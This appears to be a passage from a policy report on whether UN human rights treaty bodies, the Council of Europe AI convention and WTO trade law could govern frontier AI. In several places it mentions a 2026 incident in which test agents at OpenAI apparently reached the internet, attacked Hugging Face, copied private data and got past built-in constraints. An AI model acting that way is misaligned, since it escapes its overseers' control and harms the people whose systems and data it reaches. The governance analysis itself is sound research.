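States elect the committee members, who work part-time without a salary. Most committees are named after their treaty. The exception is the Human Rights Committee, which oversees the covenant on civil and political rights. People often confuse it with the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 governments.

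Every party must report periodically, traditionally every four or five years, on how it applies the treaty. The committee sends questions, collects information from campaign groups and others, and examines a government delegation in public, usually over two half-day meetings. It then publishes concluding observations, a list of concerns and recommendations that the government has no strict legal duty to follow. Under a newer, simplified procedure, the committee sends its questions first, and the state's answers serve as its report.

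Eight of the committees also consider complaints from individuals. The person must normally have tried the national courts first, and the state must have accepted the complaints procedure separately from the treaty. The committee can ask the government to delay action, such as deporting the person, while it considers the case. Its final decision carries weight but is not binding like a court judgment. Committees also publish general comments, which explain to all parties how they interpret an article.

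The gaps in the table matter for frontier AI because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. The only treaties that both countries have joined are those on racial discrimination and torture. The covenant that contains the right to life binds the United States but not China. Neither country allows individuals to bring complaints against it to the committees under any of the nine treaties.

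### One patient, several committees

If a psychiatric hospital detains a female patient with a severe mental illness and medicates her against her will, several treaty bodies may examine the case. The Human Rights Committee may consider the detention under the right to liberty, and the Committee against Torture may consider whether the treatment is inhuman. If the hospital sterilises her, the Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women may also examine the case, as may the Committee on the Rights of the Child if she is under 18. The Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture may inspect the ward. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities can examine all of these issues.

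The committees disagree about the main question, which is whether a state may detain people with disabilities to prevent harm. In General Comment 35, from 2014, the Human Rights Committee accepted such detention as a last resort, if necessary and proportionate to protect the person from serious harm or to prevent injury to others. But under the disability convention, disability may "in no case" justify taking away someone's liberty. In its 2015 guidelines, the convention's committee read this as an absolute ban that applies even when the authorities also believe the person is dangerous.

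A health ministry that wants to keep its mental health law can therefore quote the Human Rights Committee, while campaigners against the law quote the disability committee. Australia and Norway had prepared for this by declaring, when they joined the disability convention, that they understood it to allow compulsory treatment as a last resort. The principle that the more specific rule prevails doesn't help much, since one article is more specific about disability and the other about detention.

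Complainants can also take advantage of such differences. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights upheld France's ban on covering the face in public. Two other women then won their cases at the Human Rights Committee, which decided in 2018 that the ban had violated their freedom of religion.

Overlap can also be useful, since a campaigner may well gain from showing that four bodies want the same reform. In 2014, the women's and children's committees issued a joint text on harmful practices, including female genital mutilation and child marriage. Governments also comment on each other's records in the Universal Periodic Review, whatever treaties they have ratified. A speaker at a meeting covered by UPR Info (2026), an organisation that promotes the review, claimed that it had consistently reinforced the committees' work. Lawyers have documented individual contradictions between committees,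 but a systematic count is hard to find, so it is unclear how common they are.

### The queue in Geneva

The International Service for Human Rights, a campaign group in Geneva, reported that 143 of 197 states parties had at least one overdue report at the end of 2023, with 483 reports overdue in total (ISHR, 2024). Five months later, another 493 submitted reports were waiting for a committee to read them. The system coped, to the extent that it did, because so many governments failed to report on time. If they had all submitted their overdue reports at once, the queue would have nearly doubled.

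The International Commission of Jurists (2020) counted more than 190 reports that were over five years late in October 2019, and ISHR mentions some that were more than 25 years late. The burden of writing so many reports presumably explains part of the delay, but a government with something to hide also has an incentive not to report.

States have tried to reform the system several times. The High Commissioner for Human Rights, the United Nations' senior human rights official, proposed replacing the separate committees with a single permanent body (United Nations, 2006). States never adopted the plan. Each committee was set up by its own treaty or founding decision, and many groups value having a committee that deals only with them. Even a recent United Nations draft resolution on reform pays tribute to the "unique role" of each committee.

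In 2014, General Assembly resolution 68/268 left the committees separate and gave them more meeting time. It introduced a formula that calculates each committee's meeting weeks from the number of reports it has received. This worked for the first three years because the extra weeks came with money for staff. From 2018, the Assembly approved meeting time without all the staff needed to prepare for it. As a side effect, the formula also reduces a committee's meeting time when states stop reporting to it.

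The formula also left out much of the work on complaints. *At a Crossroads* (2026), a joint submission by Amnesty International and other campaign groups, explains that it allows 1.3 hours of meeting time for each registered complaint and nothing for the work before registration, which takes 6.8 hours on average. The groups argue that the committees needed specialised staff for complaints more than additional meetings.

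A further review in 2020 achieved even less. The diplomats who led it concluded that "a follow-up process" was the most appropriate next step (United Nations, 2020). The committee chairs then worked on plans for a fixed calendar, under which each committee would review every state party once in eight years, even if the state sent no report.

Then the money ran out. In 2025 the committees lost 40 per cent of their meeting time and carried out roughly 30 per cent fewer state reviews, according to ISHR's *HRC63* (2026). The losses in 2026 were about as large. ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026) reports that the committees postponed 51 state reviews and decisions on more than 100 complaints. The Human Rights Committee lost an entire session for the second year running, and the women's committee carried out only eight state reviews.

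The immediate cause is that governments pay their UN dues late or not at all. The United States and China together owe nearly half of the total, according to Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026). At the end of September 2025 the United States was $1.5 billion behind, according to a campaign group's study reported in TRT World's *UN rights work faces 'existential threat' as funding cuts bite* (2025). China had completed its 2024 payment on 27 December, which left the UN almost no time to spend the money before having to return it. The General Assembly amended a financial rule in June 2026 to ease the shortage, but it also cut 18 (16 per cent) of the posts that support the committees.

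In June 2026 a UN official told the committee chairs that, at the current pace, some committees would need between 18 and 22 years to review every party to their treaties once, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026). During 2024 and 2025 the committees had reviewed only one state that had sent no report. They were also receiving fewer reports, which one chair blamed partly on the pandemic, but the official also asked why a government would write a report that no one would read for four or five years.

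Unpaid dues would have hurt a single permanent committee too, so overlap explains only part of this. But separate committees make the shortage harder to manage, because each adapts in its own way. The racial discrimination committee now offers the simplified procedure only to states whose reports are long overdue, so states that report on time feel penalised. The committee on economic and social rights no longer offers it. Governments told the United Nations secretariat that they no longer knew which procedure applied to them.

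### Do the treaties change what governments do?

The American lawyer Oona Hathaway started the modern debate with a 2002 study of 166 countries over nearly forty years, which covered genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. After she controlled for wealth, democracy, war and similar factors, countries that had ratified a treaty seldom behaved better than those that had not, and some comparisons suggested that they behaved worse. She thought ratification could replace improvement, because a government earned credit for joining and then faced less outside pressure.

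Her critics objected that states choose whether to ratify. If governments join when their record is under attack, a treaty will look harmful even if it does some good. Beth Simmons, a political scientist, tried to account for this in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) by modelling the decision to ratify separately. She used factors that affect ratification but should have no direct effect on abuses, such as a country's legal tradition and whether its neighbours had joined. She found improvements, mainly in countries that were partly democratic or in transition. The treaties added little to existing protections in stable democracies, and nobody could use them safely in stable dictatorships. Ratifying the women's convention was associated with more equal schooling for girls and better access to contraception.

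Christopher Fariss challenged the data in 2014. Most scores for torture and political killing come from researchers who read the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Both organisations now look harder for abuse and count some things they once ignored, so a country whose conduct improved could keep the same score for decades. Fariss built a statistical model that estimates a government's respect for rights from several imperfect measures. The model allows the standard behind the report-based scores to shift each year, but holds fixed the standard for records of mass killing and similar events. In the corrected data, which cover 1949 to 2010, respect for rights had improved since about 1980. Ratifying the torture convention was also associated with better practice, whereas in the uncorrected data it had been associated with worse practice.

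His result depends on the assumption that the standard for recording killings stayed constant. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov argued in 2018 that much of the upward trend came from those records, since mass killing has become rarer while ordinary torture may not have. The dispute is unsettled, but it does more to weaken the claim that the treaties do harm than to support any particular estimate of their benefits.

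Cosette Creamer and Simmons studied reporting under the torture convention and found that states that repeatedly took part in reviews had less torture afterwards. Their later article, *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), documents four ways reviews could have this effect: officials absorb the standards, ministries learn to collect data, campaigners and journalists use the review to press for change, and the committees' conclusions enter national law. The article's evidence that these things happen is stronger than its evidence that each one reduces abuse. A government willing to report regularly may have been willing to improve anyway. Jasper Krommendijk studied the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland and found that governments mostly did not act on recommendations unless people in the country took them up.

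If people within each country do much of the treaty bodies' work, the losses since 2024 are more serious than the number of cancelled meetings suggests. The submission led by Amnesty International reports that 220 civil society participants attended the Human Rights Committee's sessions in 2024 and only 94 in 2025. Civil society groups can no longer brief committees online during formal sessions, and they often learn the dates too late to get visas.

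The same mechanism is a poor fit for frontier AI. Yonatan Lupu argued in 2013 that courts enforce the protections of speech and religion in the covenant on civil and political rights better than its bans on torture and killing, because evidence from inside a police cell is much harder to get than evidence of a banned newspaper. The records of a failed safety test are at least as hard to get. A prisoner's family at least knows that he has disappeared, whereas the public did not know in June 2026 that an agent at OpenAI had reached the internet.

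### What the disability convention added

The disability convention is a good test of whether a specialised treaty can achieve what general ones have not. The general treaties already covered disabled people, but Gerard Quinn and Theresia Degener found in a 2002 study for the UN that states and committees had made little use of them on disabled people's behalf. Disabled people's organisations then took a large part in drafting the convention. It turned general rights into specific duties, for example on accessible buildings and on legal capacity (a person's power to sign a contract or refuse an operation).

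The disability convention has had its clearest effect on legal capacity. The covenant on civil and political rights already gave everyone recognition before the law, but courts across the world still gave guardians control over disabled adults' decisions. In 2014, the disability committee said that states must replace guardianship with support for people to make their own decisions. Peru largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults in 2018, and Colombia followed in 2019. Both reforms would probably have been different without the convention. However, most parties have kept some form of guardianship.

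Even the UN has been slow to apply the convention to itself. Amnesty International and the other groups report that, twenty years after the convention's adoption, only the disability committee has dedicated services such as sign language interpretation and captioning, and that the cash crisis threatens those services. The treaty changed the accepted standard and some national laws more readily than the practice of institutions that had to pay for the change.

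Like the disability convention, a frontier AI treaty could replace a general duty with a precise one. But the disability convention also had a large group of people who knew what they needed from it and would use it in their own countries afterwards, which an AI treaty would lack.

### What human rights law already requires

*International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for international bodies, describes a common view among international lawyers that existing law, including human rights law, already regulates AI. On this view, states need to apply and clarify that law and should not need a new institution. The most useful part of human rights law for the risks of frontier models is the state's duty to protect people from others, including companies.

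The Human Rights Committee set out this duty in 2018 in General Comment 36, on the right to life. A state must act with due diligence, which means taking reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life from private persons and companies, without taking on a disproportionate burden. A state can violate the right even if nobody dies. Its duty also covers the activities of companies on its territory that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad. If officials had good reason to think that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the Committee could ask why they had left testing entirely to the developer.

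The Committee applied this kind of reasoning to the case of Rubén Portillo Cáceres, a Paraguayan farmer who died in 2011 after large soybean farms nearby had sprayed pesticides. In 2019 the Committee decided that Paraguay had violated his right to life by failing to enforce its own rules against the farms. The decision is a helpful precedent for holding a government responsible for a company's conduct, but it came more than eight years after his death.

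Claims about future harm have been less successful. In 2022 the Committee considered a complaint by Torres Strait islanders, who said that Australia had failed to protect them from rising seas and that their islands might be uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. The majority found violations of their rights to home and culture but not of their right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. Predictions about AI are more contested than predictions about sea level, so a committee that required this much certainty would struggle to object to a dangerous model before it had harmed anyone.

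Companies have a separate standard. Under the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, every company should find out how its activities might harm people, prevent or reduce the harm, and explain what it has done. This is also called due diligence, but here the term means a management process, not a state's legal duty. The Principles are soft law. Talks on a binding treaty for business began after a Human Rights Council vote in 2014, but more than a decade later they had not produced one.

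The committees have also begun to deal with AI directly. The racial discrimination committee warned in 2020 about police forces that use algorithms to decide whom to stop, and the children's committee covered automated decisions and profiling in a general comment of 2021. These texts concern the use of AI systems on people and contain little about developers' tests of unreleased models, where much of the frontier risk lies.

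### The July 2026 attack before the committees

Hugging Face could not have complained to any of the committees about OpenAI's agents, because the procedures are for complaints by people against states. A person whose private data the agents had copied could in principle have claimed that the United States had failed to protect her privacy. But no committee could have considered her claim, because the United States does not accept individual complaints.

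The Human Rights Committee could raise the attack when it next reviews the United States. Its last review was in October 2023, and an eight-year cycle would put the next in 2031. It could ask for a special report sooner, as it did with the states of the former Yugoslavia in 1992. The US government could refuse and face nothing worse than criticism. If it agreed, its report would depend on what OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily or under compulsion of American law. Independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council can write to a government or a company much faster, and they publish their letters, but the recipient need not answer.

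None of these procedures would have uncovered the warnings of May and June. The committees have no right to a company's records, and their members are mostly lawyers, academics and former officials who couldn't judge a transcript of agents attacking a server without expert help. They can sometimes act before harm is complete, but only if somebody outside already knows about the danger. The racial discrimination committee has an early warning procedure, and any committee dealing with a complaint can ask a state to wait.

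The treaty bodies could do even less if the developer or the victim were in another country. If the developer were Chinese, the Human Rights Committee would have no authority over China, which has never ratified the covenant. The committee on economic and social rights could ask how China regulates its companies' conduct abroad, but only during a review. A victim in a third country might rely on a 2021 decision in which the children's committee accepted that a state can be responsible for harm abroad from emissions on its territory. The committee still dismissed that case because the children had not gone to the national courts first. The United States, however, has long maintained that the covenant protects only people who are both on its territory and subject to its jurisdiction.

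The second premise is right about these bodies when the task is incident reporting, inspection or stopping a test, but too strong if it means they have nothing to contribute. A general comment on AI could say that due diligence requires a government both to make developers report dangerous incidents and to have the expertise to assess them. The Committee could write one on its own authority, without a new treaty. General Comment 36 took about three years, and the committees now do some of their drafting by email and in informal online meetings to save money. The comment's effect would still depend on national governments, and China could say that it had never accepted the covenant.

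Reinterpreting existing treaties would not be enough to authorize inspections. The Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture can visit places of detention without asking for consent each time only because states negotiated a separate protocol, adopted in 2002. This power applies only in countries that have joined the protocol, which the United States and China have not. The Subcommittee also depends on the same UN budget as the other committees, and in 2025 it carried out four missions instead of the usual eight or nine.

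## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2024 the Council adopted what it describes as the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. An existing body wrote this new treaty, so states did not have to choose between the two. The Council's mandate and the states outside Europe that it invited to the talks both shaped the text.

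### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

In 2019, the Council of Europe set up a temporary committee to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. Its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, called for a binding instrument, possibly a convention that non-members could join. A second committee took over in 2022 and negotiated the text. The EU took part, as did eleven non-member states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. China did not take part. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

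The convention enters into force three to four months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. When Albania signed in June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) put the number of signatories at 21. Fifteen are member states, and the others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay and the EU. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At the start of September 2026, the Dutch government's treaty records showed no other ratification, so the convention was not yet in force.

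The EU's ratification counts towards the five needed for the convention to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member state. All 27 EU countries are, but none had signed separately. The missing ratifications will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The delay is not unusual. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention had the same threshold and took 31 months to enter into force, a point the AI convention will reach in April 2027. The cybercrime convention now has around 80 parties, including the United States and Japan.

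States that took no part in the talks, such as China, can join the convention only by invitation after it enters into force. Every existing party must agree to the invitation, so any one of them could keep China out.

### Who has to follow the rules

The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) covers AI systems from design to retirement. Every party must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry. For other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the convention's purpose, either by applying the convention's principles and duties to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration at any time.

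The Council of Europe (2024) issued an explanatory report with the convention to help readers interpret it, but the report is not an authoritative interpretation. According to the report, the other measures may be voluntary and need not include new legislation. A government might therefore try to rely on company pledges like those made in Seoul.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* records two declarations that treat companies differently. Ukraine chose to take other measures rather than apply the convention's duties to companies. The EU promised to apply those duties through its AI Act, but only to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. That wording leaves some doubt about whether the duties cover a model that a developer tests only in its own laboratory.

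The convention also has three exemptions:

- **National defence** lies wholly outside it. The negotiators took this wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from all the organisation's work. In choosing this forum, governments had settled the point before the talks began.
- **National security** activities are exempt if a party wishes, whether an agency or a company carries them out. They must still comply with international law, including human rights law. If a system also has civilian uses, those uses remain covered.
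- **Research and development** on systems "not yet made available for use" is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### Duties and discretion

Article 16 matters most for safety. It requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include monitoring and documentation and continue throughout a system's life. Other articles deal with privacy, equality, transparency, reliability and remedies. The convention obliges parties to apply to AI the human rights they have already accepted, and creates no new ones.

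| Subject | What binds every party | What each party decides |
|---|---|---|
| Public authorities | Apply the convention to their AI systems | Whether to use new laws, old laws or administrative measures |
| Private companies | Address the risks and declare how | Whether to apply the convention's duties or use other measures |
| Testing | Require it before first use "where appropriate" | Which systems to test, and how |
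| Bans and moratoriums | Assess whether certain uses need one | Whether a use is unacceptable, and what to do about it |
| Remedies | Give affected people a way to complain | Which effects on rights are significant enough for the detailed duties |
| Oversight | Have an independent mechanism with adequate powers and expertise | Which body does the work |

Supervision is mostly national. The convention sets up a Conference of the Parties made up of government representatives, not independent experts like those on the UN treaty bodies. The Conference has no fixed timetable, and its recommendations are not binding. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. No international body can hear a complaint from an individual or inspect a developer.

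The relationship clause, Article 27, is clearer than the ones in the biodiversity and seed treaties. Parties may go on applying earlier agreements, including trade agreements, as long as they respect the convention's object and purpose. Under what lawyers call a disconnection clause, EU members apply EU rules among themselves, while the convention applies in full between them and other parties. If an AI system sold in France harmed people in Germany, the two governments would deal with it under EU law, but a similar case between the EU and Japan would fall under the convention. The clause also covers non-EU countries where EU rules bind them through the internal market, which could include Norway and Iceland. It prevents conflicting obligations inside Europe, and the other parties give up little because the AI Act is generally more demanding than the convention.

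### The HUDERIA method

Article 16 sets out what a risk assessment should cover without prescribing a method. The drafting committee developed one, called HUDERIA, from a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes four elements. A city that wants an AI system to select welfare claims for fraud checks can serve as an example.

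The first element is a context-based risk analysis. The city's team writes down what the system is for, what data it uses and whom it might affect. It then looks for risk factors in the system's purpose, its design and how staff will use it, such as a history of discrimination in fraud checks. Next, the team lists possible harms, such as a family losing its income for months because of a false alarm. It estimates each harm's scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability.

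The analysis ends with a triage. If the risks are negligible, the team can stop. If the system is incompatible with human rights, the city should not build it. Otherwise, the team continues with the other elements. It consults the people affected, especially those most at risk, and uses what they say to assess the harms in more detail. It then plans how to prevent or repair those harms, and reviews the plan as conditions change. Users can reorder the elements or leave some out.

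The four variables suit frontier AI fairly well. An engineered pandemic would be extreme in scale and scope and largely irreversible, so it would deserve attention even at a low probability. But HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining the variables and no threshold at which a developer must stop. The authorities or the project team choose the method, so a developer's own staff could again judge whether a test should continue. The analysis also starts from a system's purpose and setting, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Teams following the guidance should also consider misuse beyond the intended purpose, which would include help with weapons. The guidance is voluntary, and the Council of Europe does not intend it as an aid to interpreting the convention.

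### Internal tests, loss of control and weapons

Suppose the convention had been in force in July 2026 and the United States had ratified it. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was still in internal testing, so the research exemption would have applied unless the test could interfere with human rights. It probably could, because agents that break into software threaten at least the privacy of anyone whose data they reach. But the convention does not specify who makes this judgement or when, and OpenAI could have argued beforehand that a closed test put no outsiders at risk. Even if the convention had covered the test, the United States could have chosen "other appropriate measures", an option it allows for private companies, and required nothing new of OpenAI.

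One duty still applies despite the research exemption. Article 25 requires parties to exchange relevant information "as appropriate" on AI's effects on human rights, including risks that arise in research and in the private sector. This is the closest the convention comes to incident reporting, but the exchange is between governments, and a government can't pass on what its companies haven't told it. The warnings in May and June would have stayed inside OpenAI unless American law had required the company to disclose them.

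No article mentions loss of control. The nearest language is in the explanatory report, which suggests that human oversight should, where appropriate, include "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The agents at OpenAI got past this kind of constraint. But the passage is about systems that make or inform decisions affecting people's rights, and it isn't binding. Article 16 is a better basis for addressing loss of control. A government worried about the risk could treat it as a threat to life and require developers to test for it. But it would be hard to show that a less worried government had breached the convention by leaving it out.

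The convention similarly covers some AI help with weapons but not all of it. If a model could help a private group make a biological weapon, it would pose a risk to life, and Article 16 would apply in principle. A state's own weapons programme is exempt. Governments' tests of commercial models for dangerous knowledge are harder to classify. Britain, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, could easily describe such tests as protecting national security. The exemption would then cover the tests but not the company's sale of the same model to the public.

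### A foundation or a hollow text?

Supporters value the convention as a binding base that others can build on. When the Council of Europe announced that Canada and Japan had signed, it stressed that countries from all over the world could join once the convention was in force. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, welcomed the first signatures as a sign that the AI Act was "going global", according to Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*. Some governments like the discretion the convention gives them. North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly praised the freedom to fit the measures to each country's legal system, Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* reported.

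Critics see the same discretion as the main defect. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the principles and duties "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she seriously questioned whether anyone could enforce them. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) argues that unclear rules on private companies put the convention's whole aim at risk, since companies do so much of the development. It also calls the national security exemption "blanket", which is a slight overstatement because human rights law still applies to exempt activities, even though the convention's own duties on testing, documentation and oversight need not.

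The supporters have a reasonable case on public authorities' use of AI. A country with no AI law that joins the convention must give people some way to challenge decisions made about them by AI systems used in welfare or policing. The critics are right about frontier safety. The developers are mostly private companies, their most dangerous tests take place before release, and governments increasingly see the results as a security matter. In each of these areas, the convention either gives the state a choice or does not apply.

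### The price of wider membership

Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the setting in which states negotiated the treaty affected how it covers public authorities and private actors. According to press reports at the time, the United States wanted the duties to apply to public bodies, with each state deciding whether to cover companies, while the European Commission wanted companies included. The final clause lets each side take the option it preferred.

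The convention also makes smaller accommodations for prospective parties. The article on children and disabled people refers to domestic law because some parties might not have ratified the UN conventions on their rights. The explanatory report names no country, but the United States has signed both conventions and ratified neither. Another clause lets federal states limit their duties to what their constitutions allow the central government to do. The explanatory report says this clause is meant to let as many states as possible join.

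So far these concessions have brought in few states. By the summer of 2026, five of the eleven non-members that took part in the talks had signed, and none had ratified. But the concessions are available to everyone, and Ukraine, a member of the Council of Europe, has used the option on companies. They are also hard to remove, since an amendment takes effect only when every party accepts it. The declarations are better designed, because a government that becomes more worried about AI companies can tighten its own declaration without waiting for anyone else.

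A wider treaty on frontier AI could copy that device for secondary matters. It could not offer the same choice on companies, because a state could use it to leave its leading developers without any new duty. Agreement also looks harder to reach if China takes part, since even states that already professed shared values needed these concessions. But the convention covers every use of AI from welfare to border control, so each government had many interests to protect. A treaty limited to incident reporting would affect fewer of these interests and might attract fewer demands for exemptions. The parties could even write it as an addition to this convention, whose preamble allows for further instruments, but defence would still be outside the Council of Europe's mandate, and China would still need an invitation.

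## The World Trade Organization: modified crops, medicines and AI rules

China and the United States both belong to the World Trade Organization, whose 166 members have accepted binding rules on goods, services and intellectual property. Those rules predate modern AI and do not mention it, but a government that bars a foreign model from its market, or admits it only after tests, may have to defend that decision under them.

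If two members can't settle a dispute themselves, a panel, usually of three trade specialists, rules on it. As Peel (2005) explains, members adopt the panel's report unless all of them vote to reject it, so the losing government can't block it alone. If the loser then keeps its measure, the winner may raise tariffs on the loser's goods up to an amount that arbitrators set. In 1998 the European Union lost a case over a safety rule, its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle. It kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States imposed punitive duties on $116.8 million of EU exports a year.

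### What trade law asks of a safety rule

The oldest requirement is non-discrimination. A government may not treat one member's products worse than another's, or imported products worse than similar domestic ones. A rule can violate this requirement without naming any country. For example, if a capability threshold covered every foreign model but not a comparable domestic one, an exporting country could complain about the effect.

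The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which covers mandatory rules for products, adds a test of necessity. A rule must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. Panels consider how much the rule contributes to the aim, how much it restricts trade and what harm would follow without it. They then ask whether a less restrictive measure would work as well, but they accept the level of protection the government has chosen. In 2001 Canada lost its challenge to France's asbestos ban, partly because the Appellate Body, the tribunal that then heard appeals from panels, held that France could aim to eliminate the risk entirely.

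Members must also base technical rules on international standards where relevant ones exist, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the aim.

A separate agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, known as SPS, is stricter. It requires governments to base their rules on a scientific assessment of the risk. If there isn't enough evidence for an assessment, a government may act provisionally while it looks for more. The EU lost the beef case on the assessment requirement because its studies had examined the hormones in general, not their residues in meat from treated cattle.

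A rule that breaks a basic duty may still be allowed under an exception. The general exceptions allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided the government doesn't use them to discriminate arbitrarily or as disguised protection for its own industry. The security exceptions cover what a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in listed situations, such as trade in arms, war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government alone decides whether the security exceptions apply to its measures. In 2019 a panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia disagreed, and examined for itself whether an emergency existed.

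### Europe's delays on modified crops

In the late 1990s European regulators stopped approving new genetically modified crops, though the EU never announced a ban. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003. *European Communities Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* describes the three measures they challenged in the case, known as *EC–Biotech*: the general halt, the delays to individual applications, and the bans that some EU countries kept on crops the EU's regulator had accepted.

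In 2006, the panel found that the halt had been real and had caused undue delay, which breaches a procedural duty in the SPS Agreement. It also found undue delay in 24 of 27 individual applications. It ruled against the national bans because the EU's scientific committees had already assessed these crops, so the governments couldn't claim that there was too little evidence for an assessment.

The panel did not decide whether modified crops are safe. In *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, a briefing for a campaign group that favoured strict rules, Lim and Lim (2006) emphasised that countries could still adopt tough biosafety laws and reject applications under them. On their reading, the EU lost because it had not applied its own rules properly. A regulator of AI models would similarly be in a stronger legal position if it tested a model and refused it than if it never reached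 a decision.

The EU also relied on a more specialised treaty, the Cartagena Protocol of 2000 on modified organisms, which lets a country refuse an import when scientists are uncertain about its effects. The protocol's preamble is contradictory about whether it defers to WTO rules. The American Society of International Law's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* reports that the EU cited the protocol's precautionary principle to defend the national bans, and the United States objected that it had never joined.

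The panel agreed with the United States. According to a summary from the campaign network Our World Is Not for Sale, the panel would take an outside treaty into account only if it bound all WTO members. The United States had not ratified the biodiversity convention, the protocol's parent treaty, so the panel did not have to consider it. The panel was willing to consult outside treaties for the ordinary meaning of a word, as it would a dictionary, but found no need to.

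Critics pointed out that the Appellate Body had been more open to outside treaties in 1998, when it used the biodiversity convention to interpret a WTO exception in a dispute over shrimp nets that killed turtles. A legal comment reprinted in GMWatch's *WTO case and the Cartagena Protocol* (2006) warned that a country could reduce its exposure to other countries' trade restrictions by staying out of treaties that allow them. A contributor to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *WTO and MEAs* (2007) suspected that the panel was happy to find that some of the disputing states were not treaty members, because it could then avoid the harder question of what to do when all of them were.

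The International Law Commission's study group preferred to let a panel use an outside treaty if all the disputing states have joined it. That would be a better rule, but it would not have helped the EU, because none of the three complainants had ratified the protocol. The panel's defenders can fairly say that the United States had rejected the protocol and that a trade panel should not impose it.

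The practical effects were modest. The EU settled with Canada in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, and since 2015 its member states have been able to ban growing approved crops on their own territory.

An AI treaty with trade restrictions would have the same weakness. For example, uncertified WTO members could challenge the trade limits in Robert Trager and colleagues' certification scheme. A relationship clause in the AI treaty would not help, since it would bind only the treaty's parties. WTO members could grant a waiver, as they did in 2003 for a scheme against trade in conflict diamonds, but in practice they grant waivers by consensus. However, nobody has brought a WTO case against the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade with non-parties in ozone-depleting chemicals. The legal risk matters less when nearly every state has joined a treaty.

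### Medicines: out of the WTO and back

Campaigners for cheaper medicines got further than the EU did with its biosafety treaty, because they persuaded WTO members to change how they interpreted the WTO's TRIPS agreement. *The Second Transformation of the International Intellectual Property Regime* (Yu, 2022) describes TRIPS as a marriage of intellectual property and trade that set new minimum standards for protection and enforcement. *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy* (Sell, 2010) stresses that the required changes to national institutions were profound and costly. Many developing countries that had never granted patents on medicines now had to grant them for 20 years.

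The AIDS epidemic made the effect of patents on drug prices obvious. In 2000 a year's treatment with patented drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient. In early 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350. TRIPS allows compulsory licences, which let another manufacturer make a patented drug without the owner's consent in return for a fee. But governments that tried to obtain cheaper drugs came under pressure. After South Africa passed a law in 1997 to allow cheaper imports, 39 drug companies sued and did not drop the case until 2001.

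Developing countries and campaign groups raised their objections in bodies that dealt with health, human rights, biodiversity and plant genetic resources. This is called regime shifting. *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System* (Helfer, 2009) uses intellectual property to illustrate how it affects politics between institutions and the way states carry out international rules at home. In 1999 the World Health Assembly asked the World Health Organization to study how trade agreements affected public health. In 2000 a United Nations human rights sub-commission warned of conflicts between TRIPS and the right to health. Neither decision bound the WTO, but both gave developing countries agreed language and expert support to take back to it.

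They succeeded at the WTO's ministerial conference in Doha in November 2001. The Doha Declaration affirmed that TRIPS should not prevent members from protecting public health, and that each member may decide the grounds on which it grants compulsory licences. The timing helped, because after the anthrax attacks in the United States that autumn, the American and Canadian governments had themselves considered overriding the patent on an antibiotic.

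A licence still had to serve mainly the domestic market, so a country without drug factories had nobody to license. Members agreed an export procedure in 2003 and made it a permanent amendment in 2017. The procedure is so cumbersome that only one supply of medicine, from Canada to Rwanda, went through it in its first twenty years.

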